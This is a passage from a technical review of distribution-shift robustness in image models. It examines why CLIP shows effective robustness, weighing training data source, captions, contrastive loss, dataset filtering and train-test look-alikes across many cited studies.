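They make this precise for a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose it gives weight to k irrelevant features, with weights between m and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, σ how much the shift varies, and C the highest total that any positive example receives. If C is at most mγk, the chance that the shift flips a correct positive answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

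Γ = k(mγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

With m = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, this lower bound is 46% for 20 irrelevant features and 94% for 40. More training data can lower shifted accuracy, because at a fixed rate of labeling errors it contains more wrong labels to memorize. In the paper's simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised familiar accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues then trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, and corrupted each label with probability 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, those with higher accuracy on the familiar test set tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted one. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, and more weakly positive when training stopped before the model had memorized the noise. The experiment shows that a negative relation is possible,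 but so much label noise is unusual in a curated dataset, and the experiment doesn't establish how common such a relation is.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that so many benchmarks show a rising line because most of them don't test whether models rely on shortcuts. A shift exposes a shortcut only if the spurious cue becomes misleading or, as *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* adds, much less informative. If snow still appears with polar bears in the shifted data, relying on snow still helps, and better models score higher on both tests. The group derived exact conditions under which a shift exposes this reliance and proved that the line disappears when they hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line.

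Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates this danger with a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. Testing it on untreated patients would reveal the mistake, but testing it at a new hospital would not if most of the patients X-rayed there had also been treated. A high ρ on a benchmark with a clean line can therefore reflect real skill with new styles of image, but it is poor evidence that a model avoids shortcuts.

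Models' accuracies on familiar and shifted test sets can fall close to a rising line even when the trend reverses on some of the shifted images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard shifted test sets for subsets on which models with higher familiar accuracy did worse. Such a search is bound to favour reversals, so a few scattered images would mean little, but some of the subsets made up more than half of the test set, and their images shared recognizable features. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall diagnosis did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

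## Is the cause the data, the scale, the training objective or the language?

Most of the evidence points to the data, specifically where the training images come from and how people selected them. In the best-known study, Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of its training set, the source of its images, the captions it trained on, the class descriptions it uses in testing, and its training objective, a contrastive loss that rewards the network for giving matching items similar vectors and mismatched items different ones. They left out network architecture because Radford and colleagues had already found that it didn't affect the robustness of their CLIP models.

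### Training set size

Fang and colleagues rejected dataset size as the cause of CLIP's effective robustness, even though CLIP learned from 400 million images and a standard ImageNet model learns from 1.2 million. They based this on a finding by Taori, Miller and their colleagues that training on fewer images from the same source moves a model down the line but not off it. Adding more images of the same kind should then move the model up the line without changing its effective robustness.

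This is an extrapolation, because those experiments shrank datasets of ImageNet's size or smaller, and nobody enlarged ImageNet to 400 million images of the same kind. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) reach a different conclusion and recommend more data as the most reliable way to improve robustness. They trained ordinary classifiers on growing collections and tested them on 100 ImageNet classes. Average accuracy on four shifted test sets rose from 42% with about 120,000 images to 51% with twice that number, 66% with ten times and 70% with twenty times.

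However, their larger collections also included new sources of images. A model trained on about 100 times the original number of images, all from the wider ImageNet collection, had an ordinary accuracy of 94% but reached only 54% on the shifted sets. The model that scored 70% on the shifted sets had an ordinary accuracy of 93%. The comparison is imperfect because most of the extra ImageNet images showed objects outside the 100 test classes, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from the new sources and not from the number of images. The group measured raw accuracy on the shifted sets, so their results don't contradict the subsampling argument, which concerns effective robustness.

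### Captions and labels on the same images

Fang and colleagues needed a dataset with both captions and class labels to separate the effect of captions from that of images. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which still had their original titles, descriptions and tags. The team recovered this text for 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. For example, one photograph labelled "payphone" is titled "A Phone Call at Night". For 94% of the images, the text contains the name of the class.

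They trained one ResNet-50 on the images and captions with CLIP's method, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images and their labels. They then repeated both on smaller portions of the data. The classifier learned the task much faster, reaching 48.7% on ImageNet with the full dataset, compared with 31.5% for the caption model. The table compares the effective robustness of models from these experiments, paired so that their ImageNet accuracies nearly match. The second caption model used the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had already been trained on 400 million image-text pairs and was kept fixed. All figures in the table are percentages.

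| Trained on | Share of images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 60 | 23.0 | 17.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Labels | 20 | 22.8 | 18.4 | 8.3 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Captions, with OpenAI's text network | 99 | 34.1 | 27.0 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| Labels | 40 | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The paired models differ by less than two points on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R (renditions) and ImageNet Sketch. OpenAI's CLIP, by contrast, beat a ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy by 51 points on ImageNet-R and 35 on ImageNet Sketch. Captions alone did not reproduce those gains, and neither did a text network already trained on OpenAI's captions.

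The ObjectNet results fit the conclusion less well, because the caption models score 2 to 3 points higher. At such low accuracies, that difference is larger than it seems, since going from 4.4% to 6.6% multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 1.5. The same increase in odds would raise the ResNet-101's ObjectNet score from 32.6% to about 43%, closing about a quarter of CLIP's 40-point lead. Nobody knows whether the ratio would hold for better models. In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) warn that trends among weak models may not continue among strong ones when the loss changes. That warning also applies to Fang and colleagues' conclusion, since none of their models trained only on the Flickr text reached 40% on ImageNet.

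### Replacing the text network

Fang and colleagues' next experiment used YFCC-15M, the 15 million Flickr photographs on which CLIP-style models do gain effective robustness when ImageNet is the reference. They tried to get the same gain without a language model:

1. They started with a network trained on the images alone by SimCLR, a contrastive method that makes two altered copies of each image and teaches the network to give them similar vectors.
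2. They searched the photographs' titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the images that matched exactly one class. This left about 1.7 million images, or 11% of the total.
3. They trained the network for one pass as an ordinary classifier on those images, using the matched classes as labels.

The resulting model had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted sets. A CLIP model with the same image network, trained on all the captions, had 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

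The procedure still depends on language, because the labels come from captions. But it uses the captions only to find class names, and it ignores the text of the other 89% of the images. Fang and colleagues conclude that captions help indirectly, by letting developers train on a wide range of web images that nobody has labelled.

### Prompts and the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues also tested over a hundred variants of the class descriptions on a trained CLIP model. They changed the class names and the number and wording of the sentence patterns, and sometimes surrounded the class name with random words. Some variants raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

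Guessing can raise effective robustness (ρ). On ImageNetV2, CLIP's ρ is about 6 points. If CLIP guessed at random on a quarter of the images, its accuracy would fall from 76% to about 57% on ImageNet and from 70% to about 53% on ImageNetV2. The trend among ImageNet models predicts only 43% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 57% on ImageNet, so ρ would rise to about 9 points. The better prompts raised CLIP's accuracy but were not the source of its effective robustness.

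To test whether the contrastive loss was the cause, the team evaluated several models trained on ImageNet images with SimCLR and related methods. These had little or no effective robustness. The team also trained a model with CLIP's loss on all of ImageNet, using a stock phrase containing the class name as each image's caption. It reached 76.6% on ImageNet and performed like an ordinary classifier on the shifted test sets. Because this model was as accurate on ImageNet as OpenAI's CLIP, the two can be compared without extrapolating from weaker models.

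Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, had somewhat higher effective robustness than the contrastive models, though much lower than CLIP's. Their loss is not contrastive, and Fang and colleagues do not settle what caused the difference.

### Why "the data" is an incomplete answer

These tests left the source of the images as the main explanation, and 2022 experiments by Feuer and colleagues directly support it. They compared two models trained with CLIP's loss, one on 14.8 million image-text pairs from YFCC and the other on 13.7 million from LAION. On 100 ImageNet classes, the models had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, 75.1% for YFCC and 74.1% for LAION, but the LAION model's average shifted accuracy was almost 10 points higher, at 52.3% compared with 42.7%.

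Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to more diverse training images, but none of their experiments varied diversity while keeping everything else fixed. The source website can't explain the difference in robustness, since the photographs in ImageNet-Captions and YFCC both come from Flickr, but the two sets were selected differently. ImageNet's makers searched for pictures of chosen classes and had annotators check them, while YFCC-15M keeps any photograph with an English title or description. YFCC-15M's method changes the mix of styles, the backgrounds, the balance of classes and the resemblance to the shifted test sets all at once, and any of these could affect robustness.

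The size of the effect also depends on the reference test set. Fang and colleagues measured effective robustness against ImageNet alone, which makes YFCC models look more robust than they do in Shi and colleagues' comparison with two reference test sets. This affects the contrast between ImageNet and YFCC, but not the comparison between captions and labels in ImageNet-Captions, where both kinds of model learned from the same images.

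### When captions help

Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) found in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* that captions can be very useful. They trained CLIP and SimCLR models with the same images, image network and random alterations. They then froze each network, trained a simple classifier on top of it for each of 12 other tasks, such as recognizing aircraft or flowers, and averaged the accuracies.

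Whether CLIP outperformed SimCLR depended on the amount of data. On 100,000 images from Conceptual Captions, a cleaned collection of web images and text, CLIP averaged 53.1% and SimCLR 55.9%. On two million, CLIP rose to 65.3% while SimCLR fell to 54.5%. CLIP's score also depended on how well the captions described the images. On 100,000 Flickr images, it scored only 34.7%, because people rarely use a title to describe what a photograph shows. When a captioning program rewrote the text to describe the images, the score rose to 54.8%.

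These findings and those of Fang and colleagues can both be right, because the two groups measured different things. Santurkar and colleagues measured how useful a network's features are for new tasks, without adjusting for ordinary accuracy. Captions could improve a model's accuracy on both familiar and shifted images and still leave its effective robustness at zero. Fang and colleagues compared training on captions with training on class labels, while Santurkar and colleagues compared it with training on images alone.

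Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. Santurkar and colleagues found that Flickr captions helped only in datasets of about 500,000 images or more, and ImageNet-Captions has slightly fewer. Fang and colleagues' main experiment may therefore have been too small to show a benefit from captions. This objection applies less to their YFCC experiment, which used 15 million images.

More recent comparisons also suggest that captions play a limited role in robustness. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, which learns from images alone, on the same 10 million web images. With a simple classifier added to each, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%) and at helping a language model answer questions about text in images.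 The similar ImageNetV2 results are only limited evidence about the role of captions, because ImageNetV2 is a mild shift and both classifiers were trained on ImageNet's labels, which removes most of CLIP's effective robustness.

Santurkar and colleagues suggested that a caption might help more than any number of extra images, since extra images did not improve SimCLR. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, show that this doesn't hold for all image-only methods. They trained CLIP and a newer version of DINO, an image-only method, on the same two billion web images. CLIP's results on questions about pictures levelled off at around 3 billion parameters, while the DINO models kept improving and could exceed CLIP's average at 5 billion and above. Fan, Tong and colleagues did not measure effective robustness, but their results weaken the case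 that captions provide something images can't.

### The best objective depends on the data

Feuer and colleagues (2022) challenge the idea that the training objective hardly matters. They trained some models with CLIP's loss and others as ordinary classifiers, using labels they got by searching the captions for class names. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP-style models when trained on LAION and another web collection, but always less robust when trained on YFCC.

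The YFCC result seems to conflict with that of Fang and colleagues, whose classifier matched CLIP on the same dataset. Their classifier probably did better because it was first trained on all 15 million images with SimCLR, while Feuer and colleagues' classifiers learned only from images whose text matched a class name. The reversal between LAION and YFCC is harder to explain, but it suggests that the effect of the loss depends on the images and on how well their captions convert into labels.

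Label quality mattered a great deal in their other experiments. On a mixture of 713,000 images, many with human-checked labels, the ordinary classifier reached 83.3% ordinary accuracy and 54.6% shifted accuracy, while CLIP's method reached 53.0% and 29.6%. On smaller sets labelled only by word matching, ordinary classifiers learned nothing, while CLIP's method still worked. CLIP's loss is therefore useful when labels are poor or missing, as they usually are on the web.

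In 2023, Feuer and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million images was about as accurate, on both ordinary and shifted images, as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. This shows that robust performance requires neither CLIP's loss nor a dataset of that size. But the test covered only 100 classes, and the group had built its dataset around them, while CLIP was trained on images of almost anything people post online. Feuer and colleagues also argue that architecture matters. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, a recent design called VOLO classified 55% of sketches correctly, compared with 25% for the older VGG-16. VOLO is also more accurate on ordinary photographs, so the gap on sketches does not establish a difference in effective robustness.

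### A theory that gives the objective a role

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) propose a way CLIP's loss could improve robustness. If most training photographs of cows show them on grass, an ordinary classifier learns to rely more on the grass than on the cow, because grass varies less in appearance than cows do.

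In their simplest model, the class y is 1 for a cow and −1 for another animal. The animal feature equals y plus random noise with variance σ². The background feature is close to 1 for grass and −1 otherwise, and it matches the class in a share p of the training images. They prove that a linear version of contrastive training scores an image for "cow" by approximately

score = (1 + σ²) · animal + (2p − 1) · background

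With σ² = 1 and p close to 1, the animal has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. For a cow on a misleading background, the score is 2(1 + ε) − 1, where ε is the noise. The model is right when the score is positive, which requires ε to be above −0.5 and happens 69% of the time. On a matching background, the model is right 93% of the time. If the two backgrounds are equally common in the shifted data, the model's accuracy is 81%, while an ordinary classifier gets at most 67%. On familiar data the ordinary classifier is better, with about 99% against 94%.

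The extra weight on the animal depends on captions that describe how each cow looks. If every caption just says "cow", both weights are 1 and the model does no better than chance on misleading backgrounds. Captions can also help across classes. If the caption of a wolf photograph mentions a bare tree behind the animal, the model can learn that trees need not have green leaves, whereas a classifier given only the label "wolf" has no reason to learn this.

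The experiments only partly support the theory. In most of the experiments on real photographs, Xue and colleagues kept OpenAI's pretrained CLIP networks frozen and trained a small network on top, using either CLIP's loss or labels. CLIP's loss gave higher effective robustness, but accuracy was lower on familiar data and about equal on shifted data, so there was little relative robustness. Both versions also used features learned from OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs, so the comparison can't show what made those features robust.

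Xue and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, because they trained whole networks from scratch. They changed CLIP's loss so that it no longer contrasted images with the captions of other images in the same class, and robustness fell, as the theory predicts. The objective can therefore affect robustness when the images stay the same, at least on datasets of a few hundred thousand images or fewer.

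Xue and colleagues also argue that zero-shot classification is essential, because training a classifier on labels brings back the reliance on cues like grass. They cite Radford and colleagues' finding that most of CLIP's advantage disappears when it learns from all of ImageNet's labels. Fang and colleagues' YFCC classifier is a counterexample, since it kept about as much effective robustness as CLIP even though its last stage was ordinary training on labels. Those labelled images came from YFCC, not ImageNet, which suggests that the loss in Radford and colleagues' experiment came at least partly from ImageNet's images rather than from the use of labels.

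## Which properties of the training data matter?

Fang and colleagues ruled out several other causes of CLIP's robustness and attributed it to "diverse" training images. Diverse can mean that the images come from more websites, show more kinds of object, use more styles, vary more within each kind of object, or have more varied captions. A dataset can be diverse in one of these ways but not another. ImageNet, for example, has 1,000 classes but almost no drawings. Researchers who changed these properties separately got results that the word "diversity" doesn't summarize well.

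### Six sources of web data

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared web sources by training CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on six collections of image-text pairs, while keeping the training method fixed.

| Collection | Origin | Pairs (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 15.5 |
| Shutterstock | Stock-image website | 15.5 |
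| YFCC | Flickr | 14.8 |
| RedCaps | 350 Reddit forums | 11.9 |
| Conceptual Captions | Unspecified web pages | 9.6 |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5.0 |

Varying the amount of data and the length of training produced a line for each of the six data sources, plotting accuracy under distribution shift against ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same line. On the other three shifts the lines separated, and their order changed from one shift to the next. Shutterstock was best on sketches and RedCaps on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead on renditions.

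*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison, with five million pairs from each source. The Shutterstock model scored slightly lower than the YFCC model on ImageNet (21.0% against 22.6%), but higher on average across ImageNet and the same four shifted sets (28.3% against 24.6%).

Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on mixtures of the sources. With 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION, the models fell on a line between those of the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line, and changing the proportions moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. On each shift, models trained on a mixture of all six sources, with 2.7 million pairs from each, had lower effective robustness than models trained on the best single source for that shift. Averaging the outputs of models trained separately on each source had the same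 effect as mixing the data, so a developer can estimate how adding a new source would change robustness without retraining on all the data.

Combining data sources can raise accuracy on shifted images. Gadre and colleagues trained models on Conceptual Captions, LAION and RedCaps, separately and together, and showed each model 128 million examples in total. The models trained on one source scored 24% to 27% on ImageNet and 17% to 22% on six shifted sets, while the model trained on all three scored 37.6% and 28.7%. Much of this gain probably comes from having about three times as many distinct images, but mixing sources is a common way to get more images. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that sampling from every available source does not make a better dataset, but they consider only effective robustness, so their conclusion is too strong for someone who needs high accuracy on shifted images.

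### Why a mixture falls in between

Nguyen and colleagues explain the result with a toy model of a task with two classes. In each dataset, one direction best separates the classes. A simple classifier learns the direction of its training data, plus some noise. In a space of many dimensions, its accuracies on the familiar and shifted tests then satisfy

probit(acc_OOD) = slope · probit(acc_ID)

slope = (q_OOD · cos θ_OOD) / (q_ID · cos θ_ID)

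Here θ_ID is the angle between the training direction and the direction that best separates the classes in the familiar test, and θ_OOD is the same angle for the shifted test. Each q measures how cleanly the classes separate in the corresponding test. The amount of training data cancels out of the slope, so adding data raises both accuracies and moves a model along its line.

Suppose the two tests have equal q. Source A has a cosine of 0.8 with the familiar test and 0.4 with the shifted one, which gives a slope of 0.5. For source B both cosines are 0.6, so the slope is 1. If the two training directions have equal length, an even mixture has a slope of (0.4 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.71. At 84% accuracy on the familiar test, the expected shifted accuracy is 69% for A, 76% for the mixture and 84% for B. Adding the numerators and adding the denominators of two positive fractions gives a fraction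 between them, so in this model no mixture can have a higher slope than its better source.

A data source can produce a steep slope by resembling the shifted images more or by resembling ImageNet less. Shutterstock shows both effects. Gadre and colleagues trained one model on its photographs, one on its vector drawings (simple computer graphics), and one on all its images, including other illustrations.

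| Shutterstock images | ImageNet (%) | Average of six shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vector drawings | 12.6 | 22.3 |
| Photographs | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| Everything | 50.0 | 41.2 |

The model trained on vector drawings has very high effective robustness but is a poor classifier. Adding the drawings and illustrations to the photographs raised accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet and by 10.8 points on the shifted test sets. The full collection also has nearly twice as many images as the photographs alone, but more photographs of the same kind should have raised both scores. Variety of style therefore seems to matter a great deal for these tests, several of which contain drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that changing the styles in CLIP's training data alters effective robustness on renditions and sketches but hardly affects it on shifts between photographs.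 *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also finds that a mixture of styles helps.

### More classes or more images?

*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which the amount of pretraining data mattered most. This seems to contradict the slogan "diversity, not scale".

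Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining puts models on a higher line for identifying animals in camera-trap photographs, meaning that they do better on the shifted test than other models with the same score on the familiar test. Ramanujan and colleagues wanted to know which features of the pretraining data were responsible. They pretrained ordinary classifiers on many versions of ImageNet and of iNaturalist, then fine-tuned each one on about 130,000 camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species. The familiar test used the same cameras on different days, and the shifted test used new cameras. They scored models by macro F1, an average over species that counts rare animals as much as common ones.

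| Change to the pretraining data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer images, down to 5,000 | Falls; 25,000 images still help clearly, while 5,000 are no better than none |
| Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the images in each | No change, at totals of 60,000 and 300,000 images |
| 4, 8 or 12 subclasses within each class, same total | No change |
| Only object classes instead of only animal classes | About the same |
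| 1,000 labels merged into broader ones | Slightly lower with 232 labels, lower again with 17; even 5 labels beat no pretraining |
| iNaturalist instead of ImageNet, same size | About the same |
| Images from a picture generator | About the same at 150,000 images, slightly lower at 1.2 million |
| Computer-generated fractals | Much lower, but better than no pretraining |

The result for object classes is surprising because the final task contains only animals. It suggests that pretraining on photographs of any subject teaches a general visual skill that transfers to new camera positions.

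### Why the amount mattered here

The two claims about quantity concern different datasets. Taori, Miller and their colleagues shrank the dataset used to train the model on its task, while Ramanujan and colleagues kept that dataset fixed and shrank the pretraining data. A model with no pretraining images is on the lower line and one with a million is on the higher line, so the amount of pretraining data must matter somewhere between zero and a million images.

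Beyond that range, the amount of data seems to matter much less. After fine-tuning, CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million image-text pairs fell on the same camera-trap line as models pretrained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. Ramanujan and colleagues also trained CLIP on 10, 50 and 100 million LAION pairs and tested it zero-shot, and the line barely moved on either ImageNetV2 or sketches.

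Fine-tuning may also hide differences between sources. CLIP models trained on YFCC and LAION differ clearly on sketches and renditions when used zero-shot, but after fine-tuning on camera-trap photographs, they fell on the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. This comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the test changed too. Recognizing animals from a new camera may not depend on the differences between LAION and YFCC, just as accuracy on ImageNetV2 doesn't.

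Camera traps are an unusual test. Ramanujan and colleagues chose them because earlier work had found that ImageNet pretraining helped more there than on other shifts. Pretraining added no effective robustness on satellite images, where pretrained models and models trained from scratch fall on the same line, or on most pairs of styles in DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs, sketches and infographics. It did help models trained on infographics and tested on sketches, but merging ImageNet's labels into 232 groups removed nearly all of that gain. The same merger made little difference for camera traps, so even the order of importance of these properties depends on the shift.

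### Rare classes and descriptive captions

In web collections, some classes appear thousands of times as often as others. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examines why CLIP copes with this imbalance better than ordinary classifiers do. Robustness here means that accuracy on a class depends little on how often the class appears in training. This is separate from effective robustness, because a class can be rare without its images changing between training and testing.

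The training task also matters. An ordinary classifier chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes at every training step, which biases it towards the common ones. CLIP chooses only among the captions in a batch, and a batch of 1,024 image-caption pairs from ImageNet-Captions covers about 600 classes. When Wen and colleagues had an ordinary classifier choose among a random subset of the classes at each step, its predictions became about as balanced as those of a CLIP model trained on stock phrases. Subsets of around 100 classes worked best.

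Captions that combined a title, description and tags improved accuracy and balance over less descriptive text. Balance also improved with more varied images of each class at a fixed dataset size, with larger datasets, and with images of things outside the 1,000 classes. The unevenness of web data was harmful, and CLIP's advantage is that it is less affected.

In YFCC's 15 million image-caption pairs, 29 ImageNet classes match fewer than ten captions each. A CLIP model trained on this dataset still reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of those classes. It recognized 48% of the pictures of a kuvasz, a dog breed that matched no captions, although the text search may have missed some relevant ones. Accuracy on the 29 classes ranged from 0% to 100%, so a model can do well on rare classes, but not reliably.

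### What filtering changes

Developers of web datasets usually discard most of what they collect. LAION's creators kept only pairs whose image and text vectors, computed by OpenAI's CLIP, were similar enough. In Nguyen and colleagues' toy model, such a filter pulls the training direction towards that of the filtering model. Filtering therefore acts like mixing, in that it raises the slope if the filtering model has a higher slope than the raw data, but never above the filtering model's own. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) also proves that this kind of filtering helps, and relates the benefit to the share of good pairs in the raw data.

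Gadre and colleagues tested filters on a pool of 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl, using the same training procedure each time. Their best filter kept 1.4 billion pairs and raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2% and average accuracy on the six shifted sets from 61.2% to 67.9%. The two gains are nearly equal, so the higher shifted accuracy may just reflect better ImageNet accuracy.

Their published scores allow a rough check. One model trained on unfiltered data scored 45.9% on ImageNet and 37.8% on the shifted sets, and another scored 72.3% and 61.2%. A line through these two points on the logit scale gives the shifted accuracy to expect without filtering at a given ImageNet accuracy. The table compares this with the results of four filters on a pool of 1.28 billion pairs. Scores are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

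| Pairs kept | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption contains an ImageNet class name | 56.1 | 46.5 | 46.2 | +0.3 |
| Image and caption match well, according to CLIP | 57.8 | 47.4 | 47.7 | −0.3 |
| Image resembles ImageNet images | 57.2 | 45.4 | 47.2 | −1.8 |
| Image resembles ImageNet and matches its caption | 63.1 | 50.8 | 52.4 | −1.6 |

By this estimate, filtering made the models much more accurate but no more effectively robust, and selecting images that resemble ImageNet slightly reduced robustness. The estimate is weak because the line is based on only two points, and because the stronger unfiltered model also had a larger network and ten times as much training. Gadre and colleagues report that models trained on their pool are more robust than ImageNet models, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of filtering from that of using web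 data.

More recent filtering studies don't resolve this, because they measure other things. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from a data-curation company, reports that better data alone raised a model's average on nine out-of-distribution tests by 7.2 points, but it doesn't adjust for ordinary accuracy. Filtering can also remove useful variety. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), models trained on five billion filtered pairs did worse than a model trained on five billion unfiltered pairs on tasks involving cultural diversity. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same architecture and finds that the one trained on strictly filtered data was unusually vulnerable when objects were partly covered. The paper suggests the filter had removed such images.

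### Variety or resemblance?

The claim that training data drive robustness is well supported in one sense, since training CLIP by the same method on images from a different source can put it on a different line. This does not establish that variety is the reason. The formula from Nguyen and colleagues has a term for how closely the training data resemble each test, but none for variety. If the formula is right, adding sources helps with a new shift mainly by making it more likely that one of them resembles the shifted data. Developers could then choose good training data for a shift if they had samples from it, but would otherwise have little guidance.

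But the formula describes a linear classifier, and a large network might combine what it learned from several sources into a skill it could not have learned from any one of them. To find out whether CLIP does this, researchers need to know which kinds of images its training data contained.

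## Did the models simply see the test conditions during training?

Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, raised this possibility themselves. They wrote that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and instead works around it. Their hope was that with a large and varied training set "all data will be effectively in-distribution". They called this assumption naive and gave a counterexample. CLIP is good at reading typed text, which is common in web images, but it classifies only 88% of images correctly on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers, does better. The team searched CLIP's training data for images like MNIST's and found almost none.

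The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP, since logistic regression was trained on MNIST's labelled digits and CLIP was not. CLIP's 88% accuracy is also far above the 10% expected from guessing. Still, people who can read printed numbers have little trouble with handwritten ones. If CLIP is weak on handwritten digits because it rarely saw similar images in training, its strong performance on sketches may be due to having seen many of them.

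The training data may contain a copy of a test image, a close look-alike, or just many other images in the same style. Researchers have checked for all three, first by searching the training data and later by removing images and retraining CLIP.

### Copies and look-alikes

Copies of test images in the training data explain very little of CLIP's accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for images from 35 test datasets. In the median dataset, 2.2% of the images had a match, and the matches rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The largest gain they estimated was 0.6 points, on a set of bird photographs. In a test of identifying the country where a photograph was taken, 21.5% of the images had a match, yet the gain was only 0.2 points, perhaps because the accompanying text often did not mention the location. The team could not check how many copies their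 search missed among the 400 million training images. But copies can't explain CLIP's 40-point lead over a comparable ImageNet model on ObjectNet, because ObjectNet's photographs appeared after OpenAI had collected the training data.

A training image that closely resembles a test image could help almost as much as a copy of it. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION for such look-alikes, measuring the similarity of two images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors in a CLIP image network, which is 1 for identical images. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of sketches correctly when the closest training image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained the sketch itself. About 3% of the sketches had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 0.04%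 in ImageNet's training set.

This correlation doesn't establish the cause. A plain, typical drawing of a dog probably has many look-alikes online and is also easy to recognize. The group therefore removed look-alikes and trained CLIP again, aiming to leave it with no closer matches to the test images than an ImageNet model has:

1. They removed near-duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images.
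2. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and recorded its similarity, s(t).
3. They deleted every LAION image whose similarity to t was greater than s(t).
4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

They did this separately for ImageNet's own test set and five shifted ones. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on each test set before and after they removed its look-alikes.

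| Test set | Images removed | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 377,340 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2 | 44.8 |

Accuracy fell by more than a fraction of a point only on the two sets of non-photographic images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a model trained on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, would get about 14% of the sketches right. Removing the close look-alikes reduced CLIP's lead over such a model from 36 points to 31, so they account for only a small part of it.

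CLIP seems to need many training images that broadly resemble the test images, but not near matches. When the group removed the 50 to 150 million images most similar to the sketches, accuracy fell much faster than when they removed equally many at random. They also trained CLIP on only the 100 million images most similar to the six test sets, and it did as well on average as a model trained on all 200 million.

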